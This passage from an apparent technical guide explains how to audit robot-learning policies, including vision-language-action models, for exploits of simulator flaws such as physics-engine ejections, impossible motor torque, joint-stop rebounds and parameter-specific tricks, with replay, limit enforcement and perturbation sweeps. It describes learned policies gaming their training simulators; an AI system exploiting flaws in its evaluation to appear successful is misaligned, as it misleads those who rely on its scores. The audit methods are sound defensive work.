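| Closed loop | Run new rollouts with the depenetration limit always on | The limit changes nothing that the task needs | 87.1% | 78.4% |

For the replay score, the depenetration limit acts only on the ejected object, from 0.1 seconds before the artifact to 0.2 seconds after it. (The 18 rescued can episodes came from a longer form, which limited every body until the end.) With the short limit, 21 of LingBot-VA's 40 failures with an artifact succeeded, and 10 of its 19 successes with one failed. The score is then

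$$\frac{216 + 21 - 10}{260} = 87.3\%,$$

where 216 is the recorded number of successes in 260 episodes. As a control, Zhou and colleagues applied the short limit in 133 episodes without an artifact, and no outcome changed.

They prefer the replay score because it keeps the policy's recorded actions and changes the physics of one object for 0.3 seconds. However, the repaired engine gave 98% for LingBot-VA and about 97% for HyVLA, much closer to the exclusion scores. The replay score may be too low because the limit ends while the can still rests against the wall that caused the false contact. With the longer limit, 32 of the 40 failures succeeded instead of 21.

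Excluding episodes could still mislead on other tasks. If a clumsy policy causes more ejections by dropping objects against the wall, leaving out those episodes also hides its clumsiness. The closed-loop score looks the least reliable, because keeping the limit on for whole rollouts cut LingBot-VA's success at placing an object in a basket, a task where artifacts were rare, from 18 of 20 to 10 of 20.

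None of the four scores includes episodes that the benchmark skipped. RoboTwin scores a policy only on seeds where RoboTwin's own scripted demonstration succeeds, so it skipped 22 seeds on the can task. The demonstration had an artifact on 16 of those seeds, and it succeeded on 13 of the 16 with the depenetration limit.

The best available evidence that a repair improves predictions comes from five models, which Zhou and colleagues also tested on a real two-armed robot:

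| Model | Successes on the real robot (of 30) | In the repaired engine (of 100) | In the released engine (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 24 | 98 | 89 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 23 | 98 | 86 |
| LingBot-VLA | 21 | 95 | 82 |
| HyVLA | 20 | 94 | 90 |
| StarVLA | 10 | 71 | 60 |

The rank correlation with the real robot rose from 0.40 in the released engine to 0.97 in the repaired one. This result is encouraging but uncertain, because two models tie in the repaired engine and, with 30 real trials each, the differences among the top four could easily be chance. Only StarVLA clearly differs from the others, and the released engine already ranked it last. On RoboDojo, removing the artifacts didn't change the ranking of the eight models, and the correlation with real success stayed at 0.81.

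### Lucky bounces and learned exploits

Across all 50 RoboTwin tasks, 80 of LingBot-VA's 2,060 episodes contained an artifact, and 52 of those 80 failed. The 10 successes that failed on replay look most like exploits, because the recorded actions no longer worked once the ejection was slower. However, some of the later actions depended on where the object had landed, so LingBot-VA might have succeeded in other ways if it could have reacted during the replay.

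The repaired engine gives a better test of the policy itself. With ejections removed, LingBot-VA's success rate on the can task rose from 15 of 20 to 20 of 20, when it should have fallen if the policy relied on them. The policy's general way of placing a can therefore did not depend on ejections, although individual successes may have depended on a lucky bounce.

Its training also did little to encourage such a trick. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026) describes training LingBot-VA to imitate 27,500 RoboTwin demonstrations, without a reward from the simulator's success check. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning for HyVLA's RoboTwin tests and reports later trial-and-error training only on real robots. Imitation could still pass on an artifact if the developers kept only successful demonstrations and some of them succeeded through a lucky bounce. There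 is no evidence that this happened here.

Reinforcement learning in the simulator carries more risk. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) adds a training stage that directly rewards task success in simulated rollouts, which would include successes caused by lucky bounces. But training might also teach the policy to avoid the faulty contact. LingBot-VA succeeded in 16 of 37 can episodes with an artifact and 51 of 53 without one, so in that task a reward for success would on average discourage ejections. An exploit would become more likely if the policy could find a placement that reliably bounced the can back into the basket.

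To look for a physics exploit, an auditor should replay the flagged successes first, since a benchmark's developers have more reason to investigate failures. If many of these episodes fail when the solver pushes overlapping objects apart more slowly, the auditor should then fix the simulation error and rerun both the policy and a comparison policy in closed loop.

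## Checking torque, speed, power and joint limits

Even with a repaired physics engine, a policy can run faster or jump higher than the hardware allows if the simulated motors are too strong. An energy balance check won't detect this, because the motors supply the extra energy. To find it, an auditor compares every joint's torque and speed with what its motor, gearbox and battery can deliver.

### From policy output to joint torque

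Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, describe the whole chain for Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics:

1. Policy output. Every 20 milliseconds the policy outputs one number per joint. The software multiplies it by 0.2 and adds a default angle, which gives the target angle $q^{*}$.
2. Position controller. In simulation, a spring and damper turns the target into a requested torque every 5 milliseconds: $\tau_{\text{req}} = 60\,(q^{*}-q) - 1.5\,\dot q$, in newton metres.
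3. Clipping. The actuator model reduces any request above the joint's limit. The limit for Spot's knee depends on both its angle and its speed.
4. Motor. On the real robot, electronics drive a current through the windings, and the torque is roughly proportional to the current.
5. Gearbox. A reduction ratio of $G$ multiplies the torque by $G$, minus friction, and divides the speed by $G$.
6. Joint. The remaining torque moves the leg.

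Most simulators skip the motor and gearbox and apply the clipped torque directly to the joint. Actuation counts as impossible when the applied torque exceeds the real motor's limit. If a policy requests 80 newton metres from a simulated motor that correctly stops at 40, the robot gains nothing from the impossible request. The auditor still needs both the requested and the applied torque from the log, because the applied torque alone doesn't show how heavily the policy relies on clipping.

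Checking the limit at the motor is also safer than checking it at the joint. On KAIST Hound, a 45-kilogram four-legged robot, turning the hip also turns the knee motor. Shin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, therefore convert joint torques and speeds to motor values before clipping. The usual robot description file can't express this because it gives each joint only constant torque and speed limits.

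### How available torque falls with speed

A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the battery, so less voltage remains to drive current through the windings. Shin and colleagues write the limit as

$$-V \le \frac{R}{K_t}\,\tau + \frac{\omega}{K_v} \le V,$$

where $V$ is the supply voltage, $R$ the winding resistance, $K_t$ the torque per ampere and $K_v$ the speed per volt. For a motor that pushes in its direction of rotation, this rearranges to

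$$\tau_{\text{available}} = \tau_{\text{stall}}\left(1 - \frac{\omega}{\omega_0}\right), \qquad \tau_{\text{stall}} = \frac{K_t V}{R}, \qquad \omega_0 = K_v V.$$

The stall torque $\tau_{\text{stall}}$ is the torque at standstill, and the no-load speed $\omega_0$ is the speed at which no torque is left.

A joint motor with a stall torque of 40 newton metres and a no-load speed of 30 radians per second has $40 \times (1 - 20/30) = 13.3$ newton metres available at 20 radians per second. A policy that uses 35 newton metres at that speed passes a constant torque cap of 40 and a separate speed cap of 30, but the motor could not produce that much torque at that speed. The policy also uses 700 watts at that joint, while the motor's mechanical output peaks at 300 watts, at half its no-load speed.

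Motor controllers usually limit the current as well, which caps the torque at low speeds. If the current limit corresponds to 25 newton metres, the available torque stays at 25 up to 11.25 radians per second and then follows the falling line, so the motor never reaches its stall torque of 40. Miller and colleagues fitted a curve of this shape to Spot's knee. In one direction, the available torque is 97 newton metres up to 9.48 radians per second and drops to zero at 25.03. If the drop is linear, about 31 newton metres are available at 20 radians per second.

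Braking needs a different limit from acceleration. When the torque opposes the rotation, the voltage the motor generates helps drive the current, so at high speed the motor can produce more torque when braking than when accelerating. Applying the falling torque-speed line to braking would flag many ordinary landings as violations.

The straight line is itself too generous at very high speed. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, point out that the current also induces a voltage in the windings' inductance, which uses up part of the supply. They also correct for magnetic saturation, the loss of torque per ampere at high current:

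$$\tau_{\text{output}} = \tau_c\left(1 - \alpha\,\frac{|\tau_c|}{\tau_m}\right),$$

where $\tau_c$ is the commanded torque, $\tau_m$ the maximum, and $\alpha$ a constant fitted to bench measurements. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a full command produces only 90% of the expected torque.

A simpler option is to set fixed torque and speed limits inside the measured curve. For the Booster T1, Chen and colleagues set both limits at the corner of the curve, where the torque begins to fall. For the knee, this gives 60 newton metres and 12.57 radians per second. Every combination of torque and speed inside those limits should be possible, but an auditor who used them would also flag fast, lightly loaded movements that the motor can make.

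### Policies trained without the limit

The clearest evidence that policies exploit missing motor limits comes from the KAIST Hound robot. Shin and colleagues trained one policy with the torque-speed limit and one without it. Both reached 6.5 metres per second in simulation. On a treadmill, the policy trained with the limit again reached 6.5 m/s, while the policy trained without it reached only 4.5 m/s and fell at 5 m/s.

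The unrestricted policy had learned to run with more torque than the motors could produce, and a simulation check would have caught this before the treadmill test. When Shin and colleagues simulated the policy with the limit switched on, its reward was unchanged below 3 metres per second but dropped at 4 and above, close to the speed at which it failed on the robot.

Training with the limit also reduced the share of requests that exceeded it. Shin and colleagues explain that an excessive request gives the policy no extra torque, because the request is clipped, but still lowers its reward through a term that penalises sudden changes in its actions.

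Tao and colleagues found a smaller effect on BlackPanther2, a 36.5-kilogram four-legged robot built for sprinting. They trained a policy with each of three motor models and tested the policies in MuJoCo under constraints they describe as realistic. The policy trained with a constant torque cap reached 11.0 metres per second, the one trained with the straight-line limit reached 11.7, and the one trained with the refined limit reached 12.4. They attribute the differences to policies exploiting torque that the motors can't deliver. They compared the motor models only in simulation, but the robot later ran at 13.2 metres per second on a treadmill and 11.65 outdoors using the full method, and the torques and speeds measured outdoors closely matched the simulated ones.

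### Battery power, heat and delay

Every motor can stay within its own limit while the robot as a whole draws too much power. Using the simple motor equation, the auditor can estimate the battery's load as

$$P = \sum_{\text{joints}} \left(\tau\omega + \frac{\omega_0}{\tau_{\text{stall}}}\,\tau^2\right),$$

where the first term is mechanical power and the second is heat in the windings. The example motor draws 400 watts when it delivers 13.3 newton metres at 20 radians per second. If twelve of them do so at once, they need 4.8 kilowatts, and a battery that supplies 3 will not keep up.

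Miller and colleagues did not model Spot's power distribution limits. On hardware, both of the policies they compared had trouble producing enough torque to swing the legs forward, so the swing was slower than in simulation. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* (Fey, Margolis and colleagues, 2025) adds a power limit for an arm mounted on a four-legged robot, clipping the arm's torques so that $\sum|\tau||\omega|$ stays below a maximum. This helped keep the arm from entering a "power protect" state set by its manufacturer. The limit is cautious because the formula counts braking as power consumption.

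Heat depends on torque even when nothing moves. If the example motor holds 20 newton metres at standstill, it does no mechanical work but turns 300 watts into heat. The usual measure is root-mean-square torque:

$$\tau_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum \tau^2 h},$$

where $T$ is the length of the window and $h$ the physics step. Suppose a motor can sustain 15 newton metres indefinitely, and a gait uses 30 for 30% of the time and 5 for the rest. The average torque is 12.5, which looks safe, but the root-mean-square value is 17, so the windings produce 28% more heat than at the sustainable torque. A motor may take minutes to overheat. A ten-second rollout won't show the failure, but the auditor can calculate $\tau_{\text{rms}}$ over whole gait cycles and assume that the gait continues.

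Simulated motors can also respond too quickly. An ideal motor can switch from −30 to +30 newton metres between two 5-millisecond steps, a rate of 12,000 newton metres per second. The auditor should compare the largest logged rate with a bench test of the motor, and rerun the policy with a realistic delay. Miller and colleagues timed messages to Spot's motors and added a 5-millisecond delay. A data sheet may not be enough. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that motor firmware often contains hidden filters and rate limits, and that manufacturers usually restrict access to it.

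### Joint range and soft stops

The position check compares each joint's smallest and largest angles with its mechanical range, and its speed with the gearbox's rating. An impact can briefly drive a joint faster than the motor's no-load speed, so excess speed doesn't prove that the simulated motor was too strong, though it can still damage the gears.

Many simulators enforce the end of a joint's range with a spring that pushes the joint back. A policy can use this spring as an extra actuator. Suppose the stop has a stiffness of 500 newton metres per radian and the policy swings a leg 0.2 radians past the limit. The spring then stores

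$$\tfrac12 \times 500 \times 0.2^2 = 10 \text{ joules}$$

and pushes back with 100 newton metres, two and a half times the example motor's stall torque. The policy could use this push to reverse the leg at the end of every stride. It could also rest the robot's weight on the stop, which saves motor torque and avoids any penalty for using it. A real stop may be a small piece of metal or rubber that would crack under the same load.

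Motor torque alone doesn't reveal when a policy exploits a joint's end stop, because the stop's force usually appears separately, among the solver's constraint forces. The auditor should log that force, the furthest travel past the limit and the energy that the stop returns. Rerunning the policy with a stiffer, well-damped stop shows whether it needs the rebound. Tao and colleagues make their simulated stops stiffen rapidly near the limit to imitate hard contact. This reduces the overtravel, but a policy can still use a stiff stop for support, so the auditor should also check the load on the stop.

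The links between the joints can also break, even when every motor stays within its limits. While Fey and colleagues were developing throwing and lifting policies, two links of the arm failed and a third bent slightly. They reinforced four links and updated the masses in the simulation. The auditor therefore has to compare the simulated forces on each link with that link's strength.

### What to report

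Three measures cover most of what a reader needs:

- The share of time beyond the limit is the fraction of physics steps at which a joint's applied torque exceeds what the motor can deliver at that speed. The auditor should report it for each joint, since an average over twelve joints can hide one impossible knee.
- The longest violation is the longest unbroken time beyond the limit. A joint that is over the limit for 2% of a ten-second rollout may exceed it in fifty separate 4-millisecond steps or in one block of 200 milliseconds. The block is much more likely to carry a jump.
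- Success after enforcement is the success rate in a closed-loop rerun with the correct limit switched on.

The most important measure is how often the policy succeeds once the simulator enforces the limits. A policy may exceed the torque limit often and still succeed at the same rate when the simulator clips its torque, because it can adjust its next action. If its success rate falls sharply, it depended on the extra torque. The auditor should first enforce the torque-speed limit, the power limit and the delay in separate reruns to find out which one affects success.

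Good policies can run joints at their limits without exceeding them, so an auditor who rejected every saturated policy would reject the fastest robots. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained a running policy for ANYmal that used the full 40 newton metres and 12 radians per second on the real robot and beat its previous speed record by 25%. In BlackPanther2's 100-metre sprint, the hip joints, especially those of the hind legs, also ran close to their limits.

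A saturated policy does have less in reserve, though. A 10% drop in supply voltage lowers both the stall torque and the no-load speed by 10%. At 20 radians per second, this cuts the example joint's available torque from 13.3 to 9.3 newton metres, a loss of 30%. The enforced rerun is therefore worth repeating at the lowest voltage the battery is likely to reach. If the robot passes at full voltage and falls at low voltage, the policy isn't exploiting an impossible motor, but it shouldn't be run on a half-empty battery.

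### Comparing actuator models

All these results depend on the actuator model. The main choices are:

| Model | What it represents | Data it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal torque source | The requested torque, delivered at once | None | Speed limit, friction and delay |
| Torque-speed clipping | Torque that falls with speed | Data sheet or motor test | Friction, delay and gearbox effects |
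| Identified friction and inertia | Losses and the weight of the rotor | Recorded joint movements | Anything outside the chosen equations |
| Network fitted to motor data | Delay, friction and other effects in the recordings | Commands and movements, often torques too | Behaviour unlike the recordings |

Combining them often makes sense, for example by adding clipping to identified friction.

Hwangbo and colleagues introduced the fitted network because ANYmal's motors drive its joints through springs, which are hard to model. They recorded under four minutes of motion and trained a small network to predict joint torque from recent position errors and speeds. On movements made by the trained policy, the network's error averaged 0.97 newton metres, compared with 5.74 for an ideal torque source. Policies trained with the ideal source, or with a hand-built model tuned for over a week, could not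 take one step on the robot without falling. The legs shook violently, probably because the delays in those models were inaccurate.

Their method needs torque sensors, which many robots lack. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) describes later work that doesn't need them, including that of Fey and colleagues. Fey and colleagues used an arm with harmonic drives, which are compact gearboxes with complicated friction and lag. Their network adds a corrective torque to each simulated joint and learns by trial and error to make the simulated angles match recorded ones.

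They compared this network with five alternatives by training an arm to throw a ball under each model. The policy trained in the unmodified simulator failed to throw the ball on hardware, and two methods that randomised motor properties also gave unstable movement. The other two alternatives, one using fitted friction and inertia and the other using an older kind of network with torque estimated from motor current, produced promising throws in simulation that transferred less well to hardware. The new network gave the longest real throws and the smallest difference between simulated and real results.

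Fey and colleagues link these failures to policies that exploit imperfections in the simulator. They argue that rewarding a policy for throwing as far as possible encourages this more than rewarding it for following a reference movement. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show whether the policies exploited the simulator or were just fragile. An unexpected lag could make a policy unstable even if the policy had gained nothing from the lag's absence in simulation.

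*Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that leaving even a small amount of friction out of a simulation can matter. The six-legged robot in the study, Saturn Lite, has waterproof joints whose seals add static friction, the resistance a joint must overcome before it moves. In the lower leg joint, this friction was 0.98% of peak torque, compared with 0.13% for the common four-legged robot Go1. Because the joint's inertia is also tiny, the paper's measurements imply that this friction would slow the unloaded motor at about 30 radians per second squared, compared with 4 for Go1.

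They trained policies in three ways and tested each in Webots and on the robot:

| Training method | In Webots | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised joint properties, no static friction | Best of the three | Walked backward, but fell when walking forward |
| Network fitted to motor data | Moved abnormally, then failed | Walked forward unsteadily on flat ground, could not climb stairs |
| Randomised joint properties, with static friction | Jittered and jumped, but climbed stairs | Walked stably and climbed stairs |

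The policy that looked best in the second simulator, Webots, was the worst on hardware, probably because the Webots joints also lacked the friction. An actuator error like this can remain when the physics engine changes.

The network probably did poorly because its data came from a robot that could only walk backward on flat ground, so it had no recordings of stairs. Adding the measured friction directly didn't work either, because the policy then learned to stand still. Hu and colleagues solved this by varying the friction between zero and 1.2 times the measured value during training. They describe the outcomes without giving success rates, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

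### Errors that the limit check misses

If the data sheet is wrong, the check will approve torque that the motor can't produce. A fitted curve can also be wrong, and sometimes its values give reason to suspect it. In Spot's fitted knee limits, the maximum torque is 97 newton metres in one direction and 109 in the other, and the maximum speeds are 25 and 22 radians per second. This asymmetry may be a real property of the knee's screw drive, or the fit may have absorbed some other error. A curve fitted to slow walking would be even less reliable, since the data would contain almost no information about high speeds. An auditor should therefore keep some fast recordings out of the fit and test the model on them.

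Motors heat up during a run, and the resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per degree. Windings that are 60 degrees hotter therefore have 24% more resistance, which reduces the example motor's stall torque from 40 to about 32 newton metres. A curve measured on a cold motor would not show this drop.

Wear is harder to predict, and there is little evidence about it. The results from Hwangbo and colleagues are reassuring for ANYmal. They used their policies for over three months without retraining, even though the robot received a drive with a spring three times stiffer during that time. Hu and colleagues expect training with varied friction to help with worn joints, but they did not test it. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (2026) also did not test long-term durability, and its setup limited tests above 1 metre per second.

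The check also misses contact exploits that stay within the motors' limits. False grip or a push from overlapping bodies can reduce the load on the motors, so a policy that uses either may show lower power, cooler motors and fewer violations than one that would work on the robot.

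## Perturbing physical parameters

A policy that relies on false grip can pass every motor check, but the exploit may work only at the exact friction or contact stiffness used in training. An auditor can test for this by slightly changing the physical parameters of the simulated robot and its surroundings, then rerunning the policy. Nobody knows the real values exactly, so a policy that needs an exact value is unsafe on hardware even if it doesn't exploit a simulator flaw.

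### Running the sweep

The auditor needs the policy, a reference policy that works on the real robot, and a list of physical parameters with a measured value and uncertainty for each. Every change needs new closed-loop rollouts, because a policy that can handle a heavier leg has to be able to react to it. The sweep has three stages:

1. Change one parameter at a time across its measured uncertainty, in at least five steps, with the training value among them.
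2. Draw random values for all the parameters together from the same ranges.
3. Widen the ranges until the reference policy fails too.

At each setting the auditor records success, speed and a description of the movement, such as step length or how long the feet slide.

| Parameter | Where the range comes from | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Tilt tests on several samples | Changing only the floor's value when the engine uses the larger of floor and foot |
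| Mass | A scale | Leaving the rotational inertia unchanged |
| Centre of mass | Balancing the part on an edge | Shifting it outside the part |
| Restitution (bounciness) | Recorded drops | Assuming the simulated bounce matches the setting |
| Contact stiffness | Pressing the foot on the floor with known loads | Choosing a value that the engine overrides |
| Joint damping | Letting a joint coast to a stop | Changing the controller's damping gain instead |
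| Delay | Timed messages to the motors | Rounding to whole physics steps |
| Geometry | Calipers or a scan | Changing the visible mesh but not the collision shape |

Careless parameter changes can make a simulation unphysical. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues describe a stack of cubes whose side lengths change while their positions stay fixed. Neighbouring cubes then overlap or lose contact, and the engine produces movement unrelated to the policy. Muratore and colleagues also warn that very low masses can make the equations numerically unstable. They suggest varying at least one parameter that is visible on screen, such as a body's length, to confirm that the changes reach the simulator.

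Using the same starting states for every policy and setting makes the curves much less noisy. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) did this in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, with 360 rollouts per setting. If a policy succeeds 95% of the time, the standard error of the success rate measured over 360 rollouts is about 1 percentage point.

### Reading a response curve

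A response curve plots the policy's score against one parameter. Suppose a humanoid policy trained with a friction coefficient of 0.80, and tilt tests put the real value between 0.70 and 0.90. These are made-up success rates for it and for a reference policy:

| Friction coefficient | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New policy | 4% | 11% | 38% | 98% | 41% | 15% | 9% |
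| Reference policy | 62% | 91% | 96% | 97% | 97% | 98% | 98% |

The new policy looks slightly better at the training value. But if the real coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.70 and 0.90, the new policy would succeed in about 43% of attempts and the reference in 96%.

A gentle peak at the training value is normal, since training maximised the score there. This peak is suspicious because it is much narrower than the measurement uncertainty, and because success also falls when the floor has more grip. Nothing about a real floor would make a friction coefficient of 0.80 better than 0.84. The same peak would be even more suspicious for a contact stiffness that the developers had left at the engine's default, which may not describe any real material.

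A sharp drop still doesn't prove an exploit, because a fragile policy that exploits nothing can have the same curve. The reference policy shows whether the task itself has become harder. At a coefficient of 0.60, both policies in the example do worse, so part of the new policy's drop comes from the harder task. At 0.76, the reference policy does about as well as before, so the drop comes from how the new policy does the task.

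A policy that fails when a physical parameter changes may not have exploited the simulator, even if the task is still possible. In an experiment in *APEX* (2026), a simulated robot arm tried to insert a peg as the friction coefficient in its joints rose from 0 to 30. Directly replaying an expert's motion succeeded in 20% of trials without friction and 7% at the highest friction. An adaptive way of executing the same motion succeeded in at least 80% of trials at every friction level, so the task was clearly still possible. The direct replay did worse because it couldn't correct for the extra friction, not because it had exploited the simulator.

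The auditor should therefore also check whether the movement changes with friction. If the new policy takes shorter steps as friction falls, it is adapting and may fall only because there is too little grip. If it keeps sliding on its heels in the same way and falls whenever the slide is a little too long or short, its success depends on the exact friction. The slide could still be physically realistic, because a real foot can slide too, so the auditor has to look at the contact forces during it.

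Training another policy at a coefficient of 0.85 further distinguishes the two explanations. If the new policy's performance peaks at 0.85 and the peak is just as high, training is probably fitting the policy to whatever coefficient is used. If no policy trained at 0.85 learns the fast slide, the simulator may be behaving oddly near 0.80. As with the other checks, the final proof comes from correcting the suspected error.

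Muratore, Gienger and Peters measured curves like these for two small balancing machines. One tilts a plate to keep a ball in the middle, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. When ball mass, friction or action delay changed, policies trained at fixed values lost performance faster than policies trained across varied values. The fixed-value policies solved both tasks in simulation, but on hardware they failed in 38 of 40 attempts with the ball and all 10 with the pole.

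Training at one set of values doesn't always produce a fragile policy. In *Learning Robust Control Policies from Simulations with Perturbed Parameters*, Treede trained a robot arm to balance a ball on a plate. The policy trained only at the nominal values was already quite robust and worked on the real robot. Treede also found that the ball's friction and mass distribution mattered, while its total mass and radius hardly did. A flat curve may therefore mean only that the parameter is irrelevant to the task. The auditor can check this by seeing whether the reference policy's movement changes when the parameter does.

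### Where the test comes from

In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, Nick Jakobi (1997) proposed using deliberate randomness to prevent this kind of dependence. He divided a simulation into two parts. The base set contains the interactions the behaviour is supposed to use, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. The implementation aspects are everything else that a controller could come to depend on but that has no basis in reality.

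Suppose a sensor is known only to return a value from 0 to 13 in a certain situation. If the simulation always returned 7, controllers could rely on a false regularity. Jakobi therefore varies such details randomly from trial to trial, so that a controller that uses them can't score well reliably. He also varies the base set, but only enough to cover its modelling errors.

In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi applied the method to a robot with eight legs and sixteen motors. The simulation had almost no physics. It estimated the speed of each side of the robot by adding up the horizontal movements of the legs on that side, with more weight for legs closer to the ground. It was accurate only for good walking, which was enough because a controller that walked well would never reach situations that the simulation modeled inaccurately. Jakobi reports that the evolved controllers worked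 perfectly on the real robot.

An auditor can use the same division. Measured quantities such as mass should vary within their uncertainty. Arbitrary ones, such as the softness of a contact or the rounding of a collision shape, can vary much more widely, because a policy that doesn't exploit the simulator shouldn't depend on their exact values. Jakobi acknowledges that identifying the implementation aspects is the hardest part, and warns that too much variation can stop reliable controllers from evolving.

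Simulation optimisation bias gives a more mathematical account of why training overestimates performance. Let $J(\theta,\xi)$ be the average return of a policy with network weights $\theta$ in a simulator with physical parameters $\xi$. Training can only use $n$ sampled parameter sets, so it maximises the average $\hat J_n(\theta)$ over those. Muratore and colleagues define the bias as

$$b = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\right] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right] \ge 0.$$

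The bias can't be negative, because training picks the policy that best suits the particular samples, including their chance features. On average, the bias shrinks as $n$ grows.

Their training method, SPOTA, estimates how much a policy suffers from this. It trains a candidate policy on one group of parameter sets, then trains several reference policies on other groups, starting from the candidate. If the references do much better than the candidate on their own groups, the candidate has not learned to handle the variation, and training starts again with more parameter sets. Training stops when an upper confidence bound on the average performance difference is low enough.

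This helps detect dependence on particular parameter values, but it does little to detect errors that every sampled simulator shares, because both terms in the formula use the same family of simulators. If bodies can pass through walls in all of them, exploiting that error raises both terms, and the bias can be zero even for a policy that exploits it in every rollout.

### Domain randomisation and its limits

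Domain randomisation means training a policy across varied parameters, usually with a new random set for each episode. It is now the most common way of preparing policies for real robots, and it discourages narrow exploits in the same way as averaging over several engines. A trick that gains $g$ in a fraction $f$ of the parameter range and loses $c$ everywhere else raises the average return only if

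$$f g > (1-f)\,c.$$

A trick that works in 5% of the parameter range raises average reward only if its gain there is more than 19 times its loss elsewhere. A trick that works across the whole range has no such loss, so randomisation does not remove it.

Testing a randomised policy within its own training ranges gives weak evidence, for the same reason that a good score in the training engine does. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) also tested policies outside those ranges, using a simulated TOCABI humanoid. Policies trained with domain randomisation succeeded in 94.1% of 2,048 simulated episodes within the training ranges, and in 89.5% when the ranges were 10% wider and the ground friction also varied. The paper places the new friction range, 0.7 to 1.3 times the nominal value, well outside the training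 bounds. But it lists the training range for these policies as 0.6 to 1.4, so friction may not explain any of the drop.

Effects that the randomisation had left out caused much larger losses. When Cha and colleagues added springs to the joints in MuJoCo, the average forward speed of the randomised policies fell from 0.42 metres per second to zero. On soft, rough ground with altered feet, the policies from all three training runs collapsed within 6 seconds. They also fell on a real gym mat 6 centimetres thick, after walking on the laboratory floor.

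Cha and colleagues explain these failures by rewriting every parameter change as an extra torque on the joints, $\tau_{\text{DR}}(s;p)$, which depends on the robot's state $s$ and the randomised parameters $p$. The simulator's equations fix the form of this function, so changing a mass or a damping coefficient can produce only certain patterns of torque. Even in combination, these patterns may not match the effect of a flexible joint.

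Their alternative adds torques of up to 50 newton metres per joint, generated by a small neural network with new random weights in each episode, along with forces on the body. Policies trained this way succeeded in 98.4% of episodes with the wider ranges, and those from every training run crossed the mat. The test covered only one robot and a few training runs, but an auditor could run a policy with random torque networks to test some effects that have no named parameter in the engine. These torques can also do work on the robot, so the auditor has to include them in any energy account.

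Training can also leave a parameter fixed. *SKooP* (2026) trained policies for a legged robot in Isaac Gym with varied friction, mass and pushes, but kept rotor inertia at the default of zero. Zero rotor inertia caused failure in MuJoCo, so the tests there used 0.005 kg m². The policies then survived tests at the edges of their training ranges, although they turned less accurately than in Isaac Gym. An auditor should look for such fixed values first, since randomisation can't have removed an exploit that depends on one.

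### How many trials a pass needs

Testing every combination of parameter values quickly becomes impractical as parameters are added. *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions* (2017) tested controllers for a cart with balancing poles on every combination of three values for six variables, which took 729 trials. Eight parameters with five values each would take 390,625. Random sampling avoids this growth in trials because its statistical precision doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

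If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, it passes $n$ trials in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.05$ and $n = 59$,

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048.$$

A policy with a failure rate of 5% or more has less than a 5% chance of passing all 59 trials, so if no trial fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is just under 5%. If one trial fails, the same bound requires 93 trials in total. Lowering the bound to 1% requires 299 trials without a failure.

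Each trial should draw both the physical parameters and the starting state independently. If sixty episodes share only six parameter sets, and a bad set always makes the policy fail, then sixty successes only show that fewer than about 39% of sets are bad.

The bound also applies only to the distribution the auditor sampled. If all 59 trials drew friction from 0.7 to 0.9, they give no information about a wet floor at 0.4. The trials also all share the simulator's errors, so a robust exploit of those errors can pass any number of trials.

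Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis suggested building such sampling into simulators. The simulator would run each behaviour many times with slightly different friction and other parameters, and return the average and variance of the score. A high variance would suggest that the score depends on details that may be wrong in the simulator. A low variance would be less informative, for the same reason that a flat response curve is.

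### Searching for the worst parameters

Random trials can easily miss a small region where the policy fails. If the policy fails only when three parameters each fall in a particular tenth of their ranges, the region covers one thousandth of the space. Fifty-nine random trials have less than a 6% chance of hitting it, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 trials.

Directed search uses each result to choose the next setting. It needs a score that changes before the policy fails, such as the lowest height of the trunk during the episode, so that the search can move towards lower values. To look for exploits, the auditor can search for the smallest change at which the new policy fails and the reference still succeeds. A natural measure of size is

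$$d(\xi) = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\xi_i - \bar\xi_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2},$$

where $\bar\xi_i$ is the training value of parameter $i$ and $\sigma_i$ its measured uncertainty. A failure at $d = 0.5$ is much more worrying than one at $d = 5$. Requiring the reference to succeed stops the search from finding only impossible conditions, such as a floor with no friction.

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) uses directed search to deform an object's mesh, running simulated rollouts to find small, plausible changes that make a trained manipulation policy fail more than half the time. Some of these shapes also defeated the policies on a real robot. Further training on the deformed shapes recovered up to 60 percentage points of success without hurting performance on the original objects. These results suggest that the policies had learned too narrow a skill. If they had relied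 on a simulator error, they would probably not have failed in the same way on hardware.

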